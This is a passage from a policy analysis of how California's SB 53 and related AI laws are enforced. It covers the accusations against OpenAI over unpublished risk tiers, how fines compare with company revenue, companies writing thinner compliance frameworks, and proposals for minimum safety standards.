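The September charge is stronger than the February one because it requires little interpretation. Anyone can search a system card for a tier. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. In that case, it may have followed its framework but failed to publish the summary that SB 53 requires. If it assigned no tiers, it broke the framework. Either way, it would have a problem under SB 53, at least for the risks the law counts as catastrophic.

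Harmful manipulation is probably not one of those. OpenAI's four categories match the four that signatories to the EU code must assess, and manipulation appears to come from that list. A missing tier for manipulation would therefore matter more to EU regulators than to California's.

By early December, California had announced no case based on either accusation, though it may still be working on one. When the California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it mentioned that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

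### Are the fines large enough to matter?

If California won the September case and a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation, three releases with four tiers each would make 12 violations, with a maximum fine of $12 million. Gallagher compared the limit of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Even $12 million is less than 0.002% of that valuation.

Revenue is a better comparison because a company pays fines out of income. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes.

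| Maximum fine | How long Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|
| $1 million (one SB 53 violation) | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (a repeat violation of the RAISE Act) | 23 minutes |
| 3% of annual revenue (EU AI Act), about $2 billion at the current rate | 11 days |

In the keep-or-break example, a company that would gain $100 million by skipping promised tests faced an expected extra loss of $55 million when few people were paying attention. A certain fine of $1 million would raise that loss only to $56 million, and the company would still break its promise. The European fine could change the decision by itself, because a 5% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $100 million.

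A law with small fines per violation can produce a large total penalty if there are many violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation, because the company had made so many misleading communications. OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had patients for that product, so how a court counts violations may matter more than the amount for each one.

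Daily fines also make a penalty grow with the offence. Mills reports that in September two US senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a bill that would create a federal AI Safety Board and impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Under the bill, a company that left a required assessment unpublished for a year could owe about $91 million.

A court ruling may also hurt a company more than the fine does, because customers and officials would take it much more seriously than a watchdog's accusation. If the ruling doubled the chance that they act, from 5% to 10%, the expected loss in the example would rise from $55 million to $110 million, which is enough to make the company keep its promise. A case could then be worth bringing even if the fine is small.

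### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

A company that can be fined only for breaking its own rules can protect itself by writing fewer of them. Privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Companies responded with long policies that permitted almost anything they were likely to want to do.

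Anthropic's response to SB 53 looks similar. The company had supported the bill and already had the most detailed framework in the industry, its Responsible Scaling Policy. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than the policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law does not require Anthropic to follow.

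Gallagher concludes that if the most safety-conscious company treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", others will do the same. She writes for The Midas Project, a campaign group with an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's conduct partly supports her. In February the group had based an accusation against OpenAI on the company's detailed Preparedness Framework, and in May OpenAI published a separate framework for regulators. OpenAI may have planned the new framework long before the accusation, and the European rules gave it a reason to. If OpenAI meant to reduce its legal exposure, it had limited success, because the new framework contained the promise about tiers that led to the second accusation.

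The evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can write a legal document that promises little without dropping its other promises. Anthropic kept its voluntary policy when it published the legal one. Two months later it abandoned its commitment to pause, but fear of SB 53 can't easily explain that, since the commitment wasn't in the document it had written for the law. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, is a better explanation. Without a separate legal document, Anthropic might have cut its voluntary policy down to what its lawyers were prepared to defend.

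A company can still break the law by lying about a promise it left out of its legal framework. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a test under its voluntary policy, California could still sue, and so might the FTC if the claim mattered to customers. But Anthropic would not violate SB 53 by openly declining to follow that policy.

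The more worrying effect may be that companies become less candid. The nonprofits based their complaint largely on companies' voluntary warnings, and OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents became an allegation against it. A lawyer who reads these complaints will advise the next company to admit less. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. AI companies could receive similar protection for prompt incident reports, but it should not cover what they told the public beforehand.

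### Would minimum standards solve the problem?

Gallagher proposes to address thin frameworks by no longer letting companies decide what goes into them. She contrasts the present system with accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body of experts supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rules that auditors apply. She also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

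The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which standards would be best. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right place to start. Their concern is serious, because a law written in 2024 to require that year's best tests might now be making companies spend time on tests that every new model passes.

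However, a minimum standard could require every framework to state, for each catastrophic risk, the level of ability that triggers action, how the company measures it, which safeguard follows and who decides. The state could then reject a tier with no safeguard as incomplete before any model came out. Companies would still choose their own thresholds and testing methods, and could update them as the technology changed.

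Companies could also choose safeguards so weak that they hardly count, so somebody would eventually have to judge whether a framework was good enough. The AI Act already gives the European Commission the power to do this. California does not have that power, and it may lose some of the powers it has. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.
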